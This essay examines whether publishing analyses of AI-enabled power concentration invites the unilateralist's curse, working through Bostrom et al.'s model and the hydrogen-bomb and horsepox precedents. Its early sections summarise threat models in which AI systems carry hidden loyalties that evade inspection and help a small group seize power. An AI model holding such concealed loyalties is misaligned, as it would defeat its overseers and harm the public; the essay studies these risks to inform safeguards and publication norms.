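# The unilateralist's curse in publishing analyses of AI-enabled power concentration

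## What power-concentration analyses are and why publishing them might do harm

A power-concentration analysis is a report, paper or post on how AI could let a small group gain or entrench unchecked power, and on how to prevent it. Although its authors want to prevent this, publishing the analysis also informs anyone who wants to bring it about, so each author has to decide what to publish and what to withhold. Any of them can publish without the others' agreement, which exposes the field to the unilateralist's curse, the tendency of a group to take an action too often when each well-meaning member can take it on their own judgement.

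### What the analyses contain

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is a report that later writers have drawn on heavily. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that works on the large strategic questions very advanced AI would pose. The report starts from the fact that even a dictator depends on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. AI good enough to replace them would remove that check. The report focuses on systems that surpass top human experts in the skills that matter for seizing control of a state. The systems available when it came out in April 2025 fell well short of that, but it notes that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI could plausibly reach that level within five or ten years.

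"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three risk factors. The leaders of an institution could replace human staff, who owe loyalty to the law, with AI systems loyal to the leaders personally. Someone with influence over how a system is built could give it a hidden loyalty that inspectors fail to detect. And a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves, so that nobody else had comparable help with strategy, persuasion, weapons development or cyber offence. Exclusive access makes the other two risks worse, because the people who have it could use the systems to arrange and conceal the loyalties. The paper argues that an AI-enabled coup could happen even in an established democracy, and that the people most likely to stage one are heads of state, military officials and leaders of frontier AI projects (the organisations that build the most advanced systems).

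Their remedies are mostly institutional. AI developers should write rules that stop their systems from helping with coups, audit the systems for hidden loyalties, secure them even against senior executives, and share information and capabilities with several independent parties. Governments should require all this by contract and law, oversee the leading projects more closely, set rules for legitimate use of AI by the state, and buy critical systems from more than one supplier. Governments should also avoid merging AI development into a single central project unless other risks make that necessary.

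The people Forethought considers most likely to stage a coup run the companies and governments that would have to adopt the safeguards. A public report that reaches those institutions would probably also reach their leaders.

Hadshar also wrote *Extreme power concentration*, an introduction to the problem for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Besides coups, she describes two slower routes to concentrated power. Some people or companies might become so rich through AI that they could steer or bypass existing institutions. Most people's ability to understand events and act together might also weaken, through deliberate interference or because everything moves too fast. She expects the routes to reinforce one another. In the extreme case, a handful of people would make all the important decisions about the future.

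Power-concentration analyses range from general accounts of where institutions are weak to step-by-step scenarios, and some could be much more useful than others to a reader with bad intentions.

### Who writes them, and where

The field is small. 80,000 Hours knew of a few dozen people at a handful of organisations who were working to reduce the risk, fewer still of them full time, and of one public round of grants, worth $4 million. The grant figure dates from September 2025 and the head count appears beside it, so more people may well work on the problem now. Hadshar names six organisations that have done such research or are interested in it: Forethought, Redwood Research, Apollo Research, the Institute for Law & AI, the Future of Life Institute and the Future of Life Foundation. She also includes researchers who have written about "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose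 influence as AI takes over their roles, and the "intelligence curse", in which governments lose their reason to serve citizens whose labour they no longer need. The head count covers only people working to reduce the risk, but others, such as a political scientist or an AI company employee, could add to the literature with one post.

Much of the work appears in outlets that an author or a small organisation controls. Besides its reports, Forethought has a newsletter and an interview podcast, ForeCast. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast episode from August 2025, Davidson said that he posts nearly all his research on LessWrong, a discussion forum used by many people who care about these issues. He had already discussed AI-enabled power grabs on the 80,000 Hours podcast in April and in Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)*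 (2025) in July. In October 2025 the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of how AI development might go, published in its newsletter a detailed fictional scenario about a seizure of power. None of these outlets requires peer review, so an author can publish a forum post the same evening they finish it.

### How publication could backfire

An information hazard is a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Fact-checking an analysis doesn't reduce this risk and may increase it, because a more accurate analysis is more useful to someone who wants to misuse it.

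Hadshar sees three ways work on AI-enabled power concentration could backfire. It could stir up opposition to safeguards among those who stand to gain from concentrated power. It could give power-seekers ideas, since it generates and publicises information on how small groups might gain power. And it could start a scramble, because people who believe everyone else is trying to consolidate power may try to seize some first. She takes these dangers seriously enough to advise most readers of 80,000 Hours to keep the risk of power concentration in mind but not to work on it directly for now.

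These harms depend on different features of a text. Giving someone an idea requires content, usually something specific that the reader did not know. Galvanising opposition requires prominence and a hostile tone, but no operational detail. A scramble requires only a widespread belief that others are about to move, so a mistaken but alarming paper could start one. That would be a harm of publishing, but not an information hazard in the strict sense. Cutting the dangerous detail from an analysis therefore addresses only the first harm.

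Hadshar gives no case in which any of this has happened, though it would be difficult to observe because people planning to seize power do not disclose what they read. An argument that Forethought makes for a different purpose gives the worry some support. In defending its safeguards, Forethought suggests that leaders might contemplate seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity, so removing opportunities could prevent the ambition from forming. If this guess about psychology is right, pointing out an opportunity could help the ambition to form.

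Proposed safeguards can also cause problems, because some that guard against one group make it easier for another to seize power. In an example Hadshar gives for 80,000 Hours, closer government oversight of AI companies could make a power grab harder for a company but easier for an official. An analysis that presents company executives as the threat can therefore give officials an argument for more control, and one that presents officials as the threat can do the same for executives.

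To lower these risks, she advises authors to think about how their work might backfire. She says anyone who lacks good judgement on such matters, or has nobody with good judgement to consult, should probably work on something else. She recommends less adversarial language, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs". She also favours work that a power-seeker would find hard to misuse, such as developing audits or transparency measures, over detailed threat modelling, which means working out how an attack might go.

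### What silence would cost

The case for publishing starts from how many people would lose if power became extremely concentrated. 80,000 Hours holds that almost everyone has an interest in preventing this, including most people who are powerful today, because a rival might come out on top. The Forethought report makes this point with a veil of ignorance: a leader who did not know who would end up in control would have good reason to want strong protections for everybody. A broad consensus cannot be built in private, and the report expresses the hope that one built early would let powerful actors keep one another in check.

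People also need to understand a threat to resist it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar said that even well-connected people might struggle to tell ordinary corruption and collusion from a change that would permanently strip them of their power. A public account of the warning signs would help them tell the difference. It would also help institutions act. A legislature is unlikely to pass an unusual rule about military procurement, for example, unless somebody has explained what the rule is meant to prevent. Researchers at Forethought also expect safeguards to be harder to remove later if their advocates have argued for them convincingly.

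Delay also matters, because safeguards have to be in place before AI systems can meaningfully assist a coup. An analysis withheld for two years may come out too late to be useful. Researchers are also far from sure that they understand the problem, and 80,000 Hours admits that nobody yet knows what works because so few people have tried anything. The field therefore needs criticism from outsiders, who must be able to read the analyses to give it.

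Knowing about a danger does not make people act on it, a weakness in the argument that Hadshar herself pointed out in the 80,000 Hours interview. She compared the problem to existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster), which elites remain divided about or inattentive to even though it is bad for them too. Wars and unemployment may draw attention away from power concentration, and some of those who could object may accept a share of the proceeds instead. So publication is probably necessary for broad resistance but far from sufficient, and an author who justifies a risky disclosure by the public response it will bring may not get that response.

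Nobody has measured the benefits or the harms of publishing these analyses. The field has only plausible arguments, made by people who know the subject but disagree about which to emphasize.

### How authors decide at present

No formal procedure for deciding what to release is publicly known in this field, though some groups may have an internal one. Hadshar gave the most explicit public account of how to decide in the same 80,000 Hours interview, when her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, asked how writers should avoid giving people dangerous ideas. Her rule of thumb was that "more abstract, less detail is good for public stuff", and she said that anyone who thinks they have found a new way to do something very harmful should be wary of publishing it.

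She also proposed judging an analysis by how much the particular people it is about are likely to know already. As a non-technical writer, she did not expect to spot a technical route that the head of an AI company had missed. But she thought she might notice something that a head of state in a country with little AI of its own had missed, and she would worry more about writing that down. The test is sensible because it focuses on what a text adds to what a reader could otherwise do. However, applying it requires guessing what someone else knows, and two careful authors can easily guess differently.

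The visible changes authors have made to what they published concern framing. Hadshar said that she first wrote the 80,000 Hours profile about AI-enabled coups and then widened it to extreme power concentration, partly because she had come to care more about the other routes, and to a significant extent because "coups" seemed likelier to start a political fight. Davidson similarly told AXRP that naming the threat explicitly helps people think clearly, but that talk of coups often sounds extreme and accusatory, and that in many settings he would rather speak of "system integrity", checks and balances, or the rule of law. Softer wording should help with opposition and perhaps with a scramble. It does little about ideas, since a reader can still extract a method from a softly worded text.

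The two colleagues differ somewhat on detailed threat modelling. In the profile, Hadshar advises authors to prefer mitigations to it. In the AXRP interview, Davidson listed more of it among the most useful non-technical projects, because working through the steps of a threat suggests defences. As an example, he suggested that AI companies could deposit copies of their models with a secure custodian, who could test them years later with better methods. The two positions are compatible if researchers do the detailed work and publish only part of it. Davidson was recommending the research, and in that part of the interview he did not discuss how much of it should be published.

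He came closer to a rule on release in his April 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, although he was talking about AI models, not papers. He said that developers should release by default when they can be very confident that no irreversible catastrophe will follow, but that even a small risk of one is a strong argument for precaution. Whether this rule also applies to written analysis is an open question. If it does, publication would not be easy to justify, because these same authors think the winners of an AI-enabled coup could stay in power indefinitely. The decision would depend on whether a given document makes such an outcome even slightly more likely, and authors will disagree about that.

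Acknowledgements show that authors do consult each other. The Forethought report thanks 38 people by name, along with "many other reviewers", for comments and criticisms. The AI Futures Project in turn thanks Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, among others, for feedback and conversations on its scenario. This is decent evidence that authors habitually show drafts to colleagues, but poor evidence about release decisions, because a reviewer who corrects an argument may never have been asked whether the piece should be published. Being thanked also doesn't imply approval. The scenario is far more detailed than Hadshar's advice for public work would suggest, although her profile lists it as further reading.

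Nearly all of this testimony comes from two people at one institute, both of whom have thought about the problem. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that the work does not suit researchers who need to write freely. However, nothing prevents such researchers from doing it.

Suppose two authors have the same finding. The first believes that the people who could misuse it already know it, and the second believes that they don't. Both mean well and have shown a draft to friends. If the first author posts the finding, the second author's restraint protects nobody, and no one can take the text back. This leaves open which of them should decide and what would make the other accept the decision.

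## The unilateralist's curse and its mathematics

Those two authors are in a unilateralist situation, which *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes as one in which each of several agents can bring about or block an outcome, whatever the others do. In one of the paper's examples, a group of scientists has accidentally made a virus more dangerous. Most of them think it too risky to publish, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. A short model shows why this should happen often, even when everyone means well.

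### The model

Suppose there are N able authors, meaning people or groups that could write and publish the analysis. Each wants it published if it would do more good than harm, and withheld otherwise. The true value, V*, is the net benefit of publishing. It can be positive or negative and is the same whoever publishes, but no author knows it.

Each author forms an estimate equal to V* plus a random error. The errors are independent and share the distribution function F, so F(x) is the probability that an error is at most x. An author publishes if their own estimate is above zero.

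Now suppose that V* is negative, so nobody should publish. An author will get this wrong only if their error is larger than the distance from V* up to zero, which happens with probability

p = 1 - F(-V*).

The author therefore stays silent with probability 1 - p. Since the errors are independent, all N authors stay silent with probability (1 - p)^N, and the chance that at least one of them publishes is

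P = 1 - (1 - p)^N.

If V* is -1 and the errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1, an author publishes only after overestimating the value by more than one standard deviation, which has a probability p of 15.9%. Each author makes the right decision about five times in six, but the chance of release is 49.9% with four authors, 57.8% with five, 82% with ten and 97% with 20. (Bostrom and colleagues write that it passes 50% at four agents, but the formula gives slightly less than 50%.) The case with 20 authors is the standard example in what follows.

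These percentages are calculated from invented inputs. Nobody has measured how many authors could publish any real power-concentration analysis, the true value of publishing it, or the spread of errors in their estimates of that value.

In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) also prove that P approaches certainty as N grows, unless errors have an upper limit and the harm exceeds it. For example, an analysis could be so obviously harmful that no well-meaning author would release it, however many authors there were.

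### How the result depends on the harm and on the errors

The chance of release falls quickly as the true value gets worse. With the same errors as before, the formula gives:

| True value V* | 1 author | 5 authors | 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| -0.5 | 30.9% | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| -1 | 15.9% | 57.8% | 96.8% |
| -2 | 2.3% | 10.9% | 36.9% |
| -3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 2.7% |

The expected loss from an analysis is the harm it would do multiplied by the chance that someone releases it, which is how the 2013 paper calculates the expected payoff. This loss is small for slightly harmful analyses, which are almost certain to come out but do little damage, and for terrible ones, which usually stay unpublished. With 20 authors, it peaks at a true value of about -1.4. Only one author in twelve would misjudge such an analysis, but the chance that at least one of the 20 releases it is 81%. The curse is therefore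 mainly a problem for work that most authors would hold back and a few would publish.

For a given number of authors, the chance of release depends on the ratio of the harm to the authors' typical error. If every author in the standard example halved their typical error, the chance of release would fall from 97% to 37%, the same as if the harm had doubled. But if the number of these more accurate authors grew to 31, release would again be more likely than not. Authors who share evidence and assumptions will also share some of their mistakes, so they behave like a smaller number of independent authors.

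Beneficial papers are rarely withheld. If V* is +1, a paper goes unpublished only if every author underestimates its value badly enough to stay silent. With five authors, this happens about once in 10,000 cases.

### Why good intentions and unbiased judgement are not enough

Nobody in the model gains personally by publishing, so the 97% does not depend on authors being selfish. Selfish authors would add a separate problem, since what benefits them may harm everyone else.

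The result also doesn't require authors who lean towards publishing. Their errors average out to zero, so the typical author judges the paper correctly. Optimism would make harmful publication more likely, even with a single author. Pessimism would make it less likely, but only to a limited extent. If all 20 authors underestimated the paper's value by half a standard deviation on average, the harmful paper in the standard example would still be published 75% of the time.

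This happens because the highest estimate decides the outcome. The average of the 20 estimates is a very good guide, with about a four-in-a-million chance of landing above zero. But the highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the most optimistic author's estimate is +0.87 on average. That author sincerely believes the paper will do good, and under these rules publishes it even if the other 19 all believe it will do harm.

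The curse is worse when nobody can undo the action, because a single mistake is then permanent. Bostrom and colleagues think a milder form remains even when people can undo it, because undoing it takes effort, the harm may come before anyone notices, and those who disagree may keep reversing each other's work. Their example of an irreversible mistake is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same. He expected little harm, but the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

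Publication is similarly irreversible, but an author who withholds a paper can still publish it later. The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible and resolved to tell no one. When war broke out, he changed his mind and told colleagues. According to Bostrom and his co-authors, this set off the British bomb project. Each time an author reconsiders withholding, they have another chance to publish by mistake, which they cannot undo. If five authors each judged the paper in the standard example four times, with an independent error each time, the chance of release would be 97%, the same as if 20 authors each judged it once. People's later judgments resemble their first ones, so the real effect must be smaller, but reconsidering still makes release more likely.

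### Auctions

Long before the unilateralist's curse had its name, economists knew a version of it called the winner's curse, which three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield described in 1971. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, explains it with an example in which several companies bid for the right to drill on the same land. The oil is worth the same to all of them, and their experts' estimates are right on average, but some are far too high and others far too low. The company with the highest estimate tends to win, and so tends to pay too much. Bostrom and colleagues think the two curses have the same basic structure, though a bidder wants a profit and an author, in their model, wants the common good.

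An experiment Thaler reports shows how little the average opinion matters. In 48 auctions, Max Bazerman and William Samuelson sold business students jars of coins and other small objects. Each jar was worth $8. The students underestimated the value, with an average estimate of $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

"The more bidders there are, the more cautiously you need to bid," Thaler advises in Michigan Public's *How to avoid 'The Winner's Curse'* (2025). But in experiments by John Kagel and Dan Levin, which Thaler also describes, people bid more aggressively in larger groups. Groups of three to five bidders made 65% of the profit that theory predicts for rational bidders. In groups of six or seven, bidders lost an average of 88 cents per auction, where theory predicted a profit of $4.68.

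Part of this may be peculiar to auctions. More rivals give a bidder a reason to bid lower, but also a reason to bid higher, because a low bid is less likely to win. An author who cares only about the common good has nothing to win, so more colleagues should only mean more caution. However, bidders have the advantage of finding out what the prize was worth and losing their own money when they misjudge it. An author whose paper helped someone seize power might never learn of it.

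### Would rational authors escape?

Thaler notes that the winner's curse cannot occur if all bidders are rational, because a rational bidder takes into account that winning suggests they guessed too high. The forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* applies the same reasoning to publication, and objects that informal discussions of the unilateralist's curse often leave it out.

In the post's version, each author's impression of whether a paper is good or bad is right with some fixed probability. An author's choice makes a difference only if nobody else publishes. Suppose all the others publish whenever their impression is favourable. If they are all silent, their impressions must all be unfavourable, so an author who likes the paper should conclude that they have probably missed something, and stay silent too. But if everybody reasons this way, everybody stays silent whatever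 they think, and nobody can infer anything from silence. An author who likes the paper then has only their own impression to rely on, which favours publishing.

Authors can mitigate the curse by randomising, so that an author with a favourable impression of a paper publishes it only some of the time. In the post's example, 15 authors each judge the paper correctly 75% of the time. If good and bad papers are equally common and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, an author who likes the paper should publish it with a probability of about 15%. A harmful paper is then published about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if the authors all follow their impressions. However, randomising also leaves a beneficial paper unpublished about 18% of the time.

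So the 97% in the standard example applies to authors who act directly on their own estimates. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge this, but doubt that people can do the calculations needed to act otherwise. The experimental evidence mostly supports them. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) compares several theories with bids that Charles Holt and Roger Sherman collected in 1994. In their winner's curse design, the average bid was 3.78, while fully rational buyers would have bid about 3. In a design where naive buyers would bid too little, the average was 0.74 and the rational bid about 1. People bid well when neither effect was present, averaging 2.03 against a rational bid of 2, so their errors in the other designs came from failing to consider what it would mean for their offer to succeed.

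As counterevidence, the forum post cites a study of federal auctions in which firms behaved impressively rationally. Those firms had money at stake and could learn from earlier sales. People who write power-concentration analyses get no such feedback, so the naive version seems the better first approximation for them, although a writer who has heard of the curse may well do somewhat better than the formula implies.

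### Juries

A jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785 seems at first to conflict with the unilateralist's curse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, it assumes that each member of a group has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that members are right or wrong independently of one another. A majority vote then becomes more reliable as the group grows (counting only odd-sized groups, to avoid ties), and its reliability approaches certainty.

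The authors in the worked case meet these conditions, since each is right 84% of the time. If five of them voted on the harmful paper, a majority would wrongly approve it 3.1% of the time. If any of the five can publish alone, it is published 57.8% of the time. With 20 authors, a majority would approve it in fewer than one case in 10,000, but the chance that somebody releases it is 97%. The people and their judgements are the same in both calculations, and the gap grows because each added voter contributes information to the average, while each added author who can publish alone is another chance of an extreme estimate.

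### Races, free-riding and recklessness

People sometimes use the name for other problems. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on competition to build artificial general intelligence, applies it to a winner-takes-all race. In that race, a developer that thinks it is safer than its rival has more reason to move first when it expects a catastrophe to be worse. Unlike in the model of Bostrom and colleagues, the developer cares who acts. In their model, V* is the same whoever publishes, and an author who expects more harm becomes less likely to publish.

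Researchers can also race, for credit or for influence over a debate. Racing differs from the curse, which would disappear if everyone knew V* exactly, because well-meaning authors would then never release a harmful paper. Rivals who wanted to be first might still release it.

Free-riding usually produces too little of something, such as pollution control, because each person hopes that others will do the work. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) therefore treats pollution as more a matter of coordination than of unilateralism. A free-rider also gains by breaking a rule that others keep, whereas a well-meaning author does not. A technical addendum, *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2012), analyses identical agents who share a goal. If they all follow the best common strategy, none of them can serve that goal better by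 departing from it alone. So authors under the curse need a better rule and some confidence that others will follow it, but they don't need bribes or punishments to keep it.

The curse does not require a reckless author, one who fails to consider the harm or doesn't care about it, because everyone in the model considers the harm honestly. Recklessness is still the easiest explanation afterwards, since people see only the author who published. In 1979 the staff of the magazine *The Progressive* worked out and published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, which the governments that knew it had kept secret. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the staff had weighed the danger of helping other countries build the weapon against the benefit of opening nuclear policy to public scrutiny. One can think they were wrong without thinking they were careless. Trying to identify a careless author in advance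 would not help much, because excluding one of the 20 authors in the standard example would lower the chance of release only from 96.8% to 96.2%.

### When one person can block

The same arithmetic works in reverse when publication needs everybody's consent. In a spoiler case any one agent can block an action, and good actions fail too often. Suppose that five reviewers can each veto a paper whose true value is +1, and that their errors are the same as before. Each will wrongly judge it harmful with probability 15.9%, so at least one will veto it with probability

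1 - (1 - 0.159)^5 = 57.8%.

This is the same as the chance that one of five authors releases a paper worth -1 when each can publish alone. When each author has a veto, the lowest estimate decides. The United Nations Security Council has this rule for its five permanent members, each of whom can veto a resolution. Bostrom and colleagues concede that some vetoes reflect national interests, but suggest that others may come from honest disagreement about the common good.

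Vetoes do stop harmful papers, since a paper worth -1 gets through only if all five reviewers misjudge it, which happens about once in 10,000 cases. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) studied this trade-off between approving bad projects and rejecting good ones in organisations whose members make mistakes. In a "polyarchy", several decision-makers can each go ahead independently, while in a "hierarchy", a project needs approval at every level. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), also by Sah and Stiglitz, covers committees, which fall between the two. In a committee of fixed size, requiring more members to agree means approving fewer bad projects and rejecting more good ones.

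With five people and papers worth either +1 or -1, letting anyone publish gives a better average result than letting anyone veto if more than half of the papers are good, and a worse one if more than half are bad. In the working-paper version of their study, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) judged the conditions that favour polyarchy to be more plausible. They were writing about economic projects, though, and the losses from a bad investment are usually limited. If the worst papers could do far more harm than the best ones could do good, a veto could be the better rule even in a field where most papers are worth publishing.

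## Whether publishing in this field fits the model

The standard example gives a 97% chance of release because its authors meet the model's assumptions. Anyone who wants to apply that result to power-concentration analyses has to accept six premises:

1. Several authors could publish the same analysis.
2. One release is enough, and nobody can undo it.
3. The value of the release does not depend on who makes it.
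4. The authors share an aim and differ only in their estimates.
5. Their errors are independent.
6. The true value may be negative.

If all six conditions hold, the curse applies. This field has no well-documented dispute over whether to publish an analysis, so the closest comparisons come from nuclear weapons and virology. In both, someone published despite strong objections.

### The hydrogen-bomb article

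Early in 1979 *The Progressive* was preparing to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government offered to rewrite it without the secret parts, but the magazine refused (*The H-Bomb Case*). On 9 March a federal court stopped publication at the government's request, as the judge recounts in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979). According to the reference publisher EBSCO, experts on both sides agreed that the article was accurate but disagreed about how much harm it could do. Government witnesses thought it could help others build a bomb, while defence witnesses replied that scientists already knew what was in it. *The United States vs. The Progressive* reproduces an opinion from the case that an independent panel might well find that many competent scientists could work out the article's contents from public documents.

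On 26 March Warren issued a preliminary injunction. He reasoned that a wrong ruling against the magazine would infringe the freedom of the press, while a wrong ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all" (quoted in First Amendment Encyclopedia, *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*). He also saw no plausible reason why people needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. The magazine stayed under restraint for six months and nineteen days. During that time other newspapers published the information, so the government gave up, and the article appeared in November.

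Bostrom and colleagues, writing 37 years later, thought it was perhaps too soon to say whether publishing the article was an error. Settling that would require finding out whether the article helped any country build a bomb, and whether the debate it started did any good. The disagreement was only partly about facts, such as how much the article added to what foreign physicists knew. Even with the same evidence, the editors and the government would probably have disagreed about how much secrecy a democracy should accept for the sake of safety.

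### The horsepox paper

A team led by David Evans at the University of Alberta built horsepox virus from synthetic DNA, funded by Tonix, a company that wanted a new smallpox vaccine. Horsepox virus does not cause disease in humans, but a close relative causes smallpox, which killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century before a global campaign eradicated it. Two leading journals rejected the paper before *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018, according to Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018). The following month, Lewis (2018) asked in *Horsepox synthesis* whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse, in which one scientist out of 100 goes ahead with work that should not be done.

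Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, argues that the horsepox paper made it easier to recreate smallpox, and that studying horsepox as a vaccine did not require publishing the method. Several people had written to the publisher to advise against publication, but its internal committee reviewed the paper and went ahead. Inglesby thinks journals are a poor last line of defence because one journal can accept a paper that many others have refused. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, found that the scientific case for the vaccine was weak and the business case was weaker.

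The paper's defenders mostly deny that it added much. Noyce and Evans write in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018) that talented scientists did not need a blueprint, and that the work still takes advanced training and facilities few people have. Thiel, the paper's academic editor, points out in *Synthetic viruses* (2018) that other researchers had already published the individual steps. DiEuliis and Gronvall, who had no part in the work, concluded in *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits* (2018) that the paper might help experienced people but would still leave them a good deal to do.

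Four Canadian federal agencies evaluated the paper at the request of Evans's team. But the World Health Organization committee that oversees smallpox research, of which Evans was a member, learned of the work only after he had finished it, according to Inglesby.

The case for calling this an error is stronger than in the hydrogen-bomb dispute, because there seems to have been a safer way to get the same benefit. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a horsepox strain and has said it would have shared it. If so, building the virus was probably a mistake even if no harm ever comes of it. People still disagree about whether publishing the method did more harm than good. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, a later history, describes the method as a protocol that many molecular biologists could carry out, for a kind of virus that people had considered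 infeasible to synthesise. It also reports that the paper led the US government and DNA manufacturers to consider stricter screening of orders. The lack of a smallpox outbreak since then is weak evidence that publishing was safe, because a small increase in the chance of a catastrophe usually wouldn't cause one.

### Are there several authors, and is one release enough?

With only one able author there is no curse, just a 15.9% chance that this person misjudges a paper worth -1. A second able author raises the chance that at least one of them misjudges it to 29%, so the curse can arise even in a field of a few dozen people. Even a new finding may have several able authors, because people who work on the same questions tend to find the same things. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes how two virology groups in 2011 used different experiments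 and reached the same general conclusion about a dangerous influenza virus. In 1939 Rotblat assumed, correctly, that other physicists were doing experiments like his. An author who sends a draft to five colleagues also creates five more able authors.

But an author counts only if they could publish the analysis and also think of it. If each of the 20 authors in the standard example had only a one-in-four chance of having the idea, the chance of release would fall from 97% to 55%. So the premise is most likely to hold for fairly obvious analyses, which also reveal the least.

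The premise that one release is enough is shakier, because release comes in degrees. Evans described the horsepox work at a World Health Organization meeting in November 2016. A company press release followed in March 2017, a report of the meeting in May, an article in *Science* in July and the full paper the next January. It is hard to say when the information became public. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, thinks synthetic biologists already knew that such viruses could be made, but that most other people would not have made the connection until news articles spelled it out. He considers even citing an already public hazard slightly harmful, and he leaves out such citations himself.

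Lewis and colleagues compare hazardous information to puzzle pieces. A piece is less dangerous while many others are missing, and the hardest piece to find is the most dangerous. On this view, a first paper that only names a weakness may do little harm, while a later one that supplies the missing step does a lot.

This weakens the premise, but the curse still applies. If release happens in stages, each stage is a separate decision with its own true value, and any author able to take the next stage can do so alone. Nobody can reverse a stage once it is taken. Stages do give others time to object. Fourteen months passed between the 2016 meeting and the horsepox paper, and critics wrote their letters in that time but did not persuade the publisher.

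### Does it matter who publishes, and why?

A well-known institute and an anonymous forum user could post the same text and reach very different audiences. Bostrom and colleagues assume that a release has the same value whoever makes it, but the model can be changed to give each author a separate true value. Suppose a release would be worth -2 from any of ten prominent authors and -0.5 from any of ten obscure ones, with errors as before. At least one prominent author publishes in 21% of cases, and at least one obscure author in 97.5%. Release is still almost certain, but it usually comes from an author who does less damage by publishing.

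Obscurity offers limited reassurance, because a post stays obscure only while every prominent reader leaves it alone. Critics can spread it too. Lewis and colleagues warn that a public outcry over a release publicises the information and shows bad actors which approaches experts fear. Prominence can also increase the benefit, since legislators are more likely to read a well-known author. The added benefit could outweigh the added harm for a warning addressed to institutions, but probably not for a set of instructions, because people who want instructions will go looking for them.

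Authors also differ in what they want. Evans's funder hoped to sell a vaccine, and Noyce and Evans mention that synthesising the virus gave them commercial freedom to operate. Researchers who write about power concentration may want influence, a job or the next grant. Even authors with no private interest may value the same outcome differently. 80,000 Hours notes that some concentration of power could reduce other dangers, since a sole AI developer would face no competitive pressure to neglect safety, but that it could also make some dangers worse. Two authors might agree on exactly what a paper would do and still disagree about whether it would do more good than harm.

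The arithmetic is the same whether an author values release most highly because of a mistake or because of different priorities, since that author still decides. But if authors differ only in their estimates, there is a right answer, and more evidence should bring them closer to it. Sharing evidence won't help if they differ in values, because the author who publishes has then imposed their own priorities on everyone else.

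In practice, it is hard to tell whether people disagree because they have different values or because they estimate the risks differently. The horsepox experts read the same paper and still disagreed, both in the two commentaries that *Re-creation of Horsepox Virus* (Imperiale, 2018) introduced in March and in the four opinion pieces that *Horsepox* (Coyne, 2018) introduced in October. They may have weighed safety and scientific freedom differently, or made different guesses about what a hostile laboratory could do. I expect any group of power-concentration researchers to contain both kinds of disagreement.

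### How much do authors' errors overlap?

The model's assumption that fits this field worst is that people make their estimates independently. Researchers in the field often have similar training, depend on the same few funders and post on the same forums, and they comment on one another's drafts. If they all hold the same mistaken belief about what governments already know, 20 estimates from them are not 20 separate chances of a mistake.

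We can see how much this matters by splitting each author's error into a shared part, C, and a personal part, each with half the variance and therefore a standard deviation of 0.707. Each author's total error still has a standard deviation of 1, so a single author still misjudges the harmful paper 15.9% of the time.

Now suppose that C takes a particular value c. An author stays silent if their personal error is below 1 - c, which has probability Φ((1 - c)/0.707), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Given c, the authors are independent, so the chance that at least one of the 20 publishes is

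1 - Φ((1 - c)/0.707)^20.

| Shared error c | Chance of release with 20 authors |
|---|---|
| -0.707 (everyone leans towards caution) | 15% |
| 0 | 81% |
| +0.707 (everyone leans towards publishing) | nearly 100% |

Averaging over all possible values of c, weighted by how likely each is, gives a 65% chance that one of the 20 authors releases the paper, about the same as with six independent authors. With five authors, going from independent errors to half-shared errors lowers the chance from 58% to 41%. The one-half is an assumption, since nobody has measured how much of their error these authors share.

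So overlap weakens the curse, but it also makes the group a worse judge. The average of the 20 estimates almost never favours publishing the harmful paper when errors are independent, but it does so 8% of the time when half the variance is shared, because averaging doesn't remove an error that everyone makes.

The shared part may also lean in one direction. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people are unable to act only because they once judged the act to be bad and stopped preparing for it. Something similar could happen here, since a researcher who thinks that warnings about power grabs do more harm than good will probably choose another subject and leave the warnings to people who believe in them.

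### Could publication really do more harm than good?

The curse does no damage if every paper is worth publishing, and one could argue that nearly all of them are. Heads of state and company executives have advisers and know their own institutions better than any outside researcher does, so the public has far more to learn from an analysis of power concentration. On this view, such an analysis will usually help defenders more than people trying to concentrate power.

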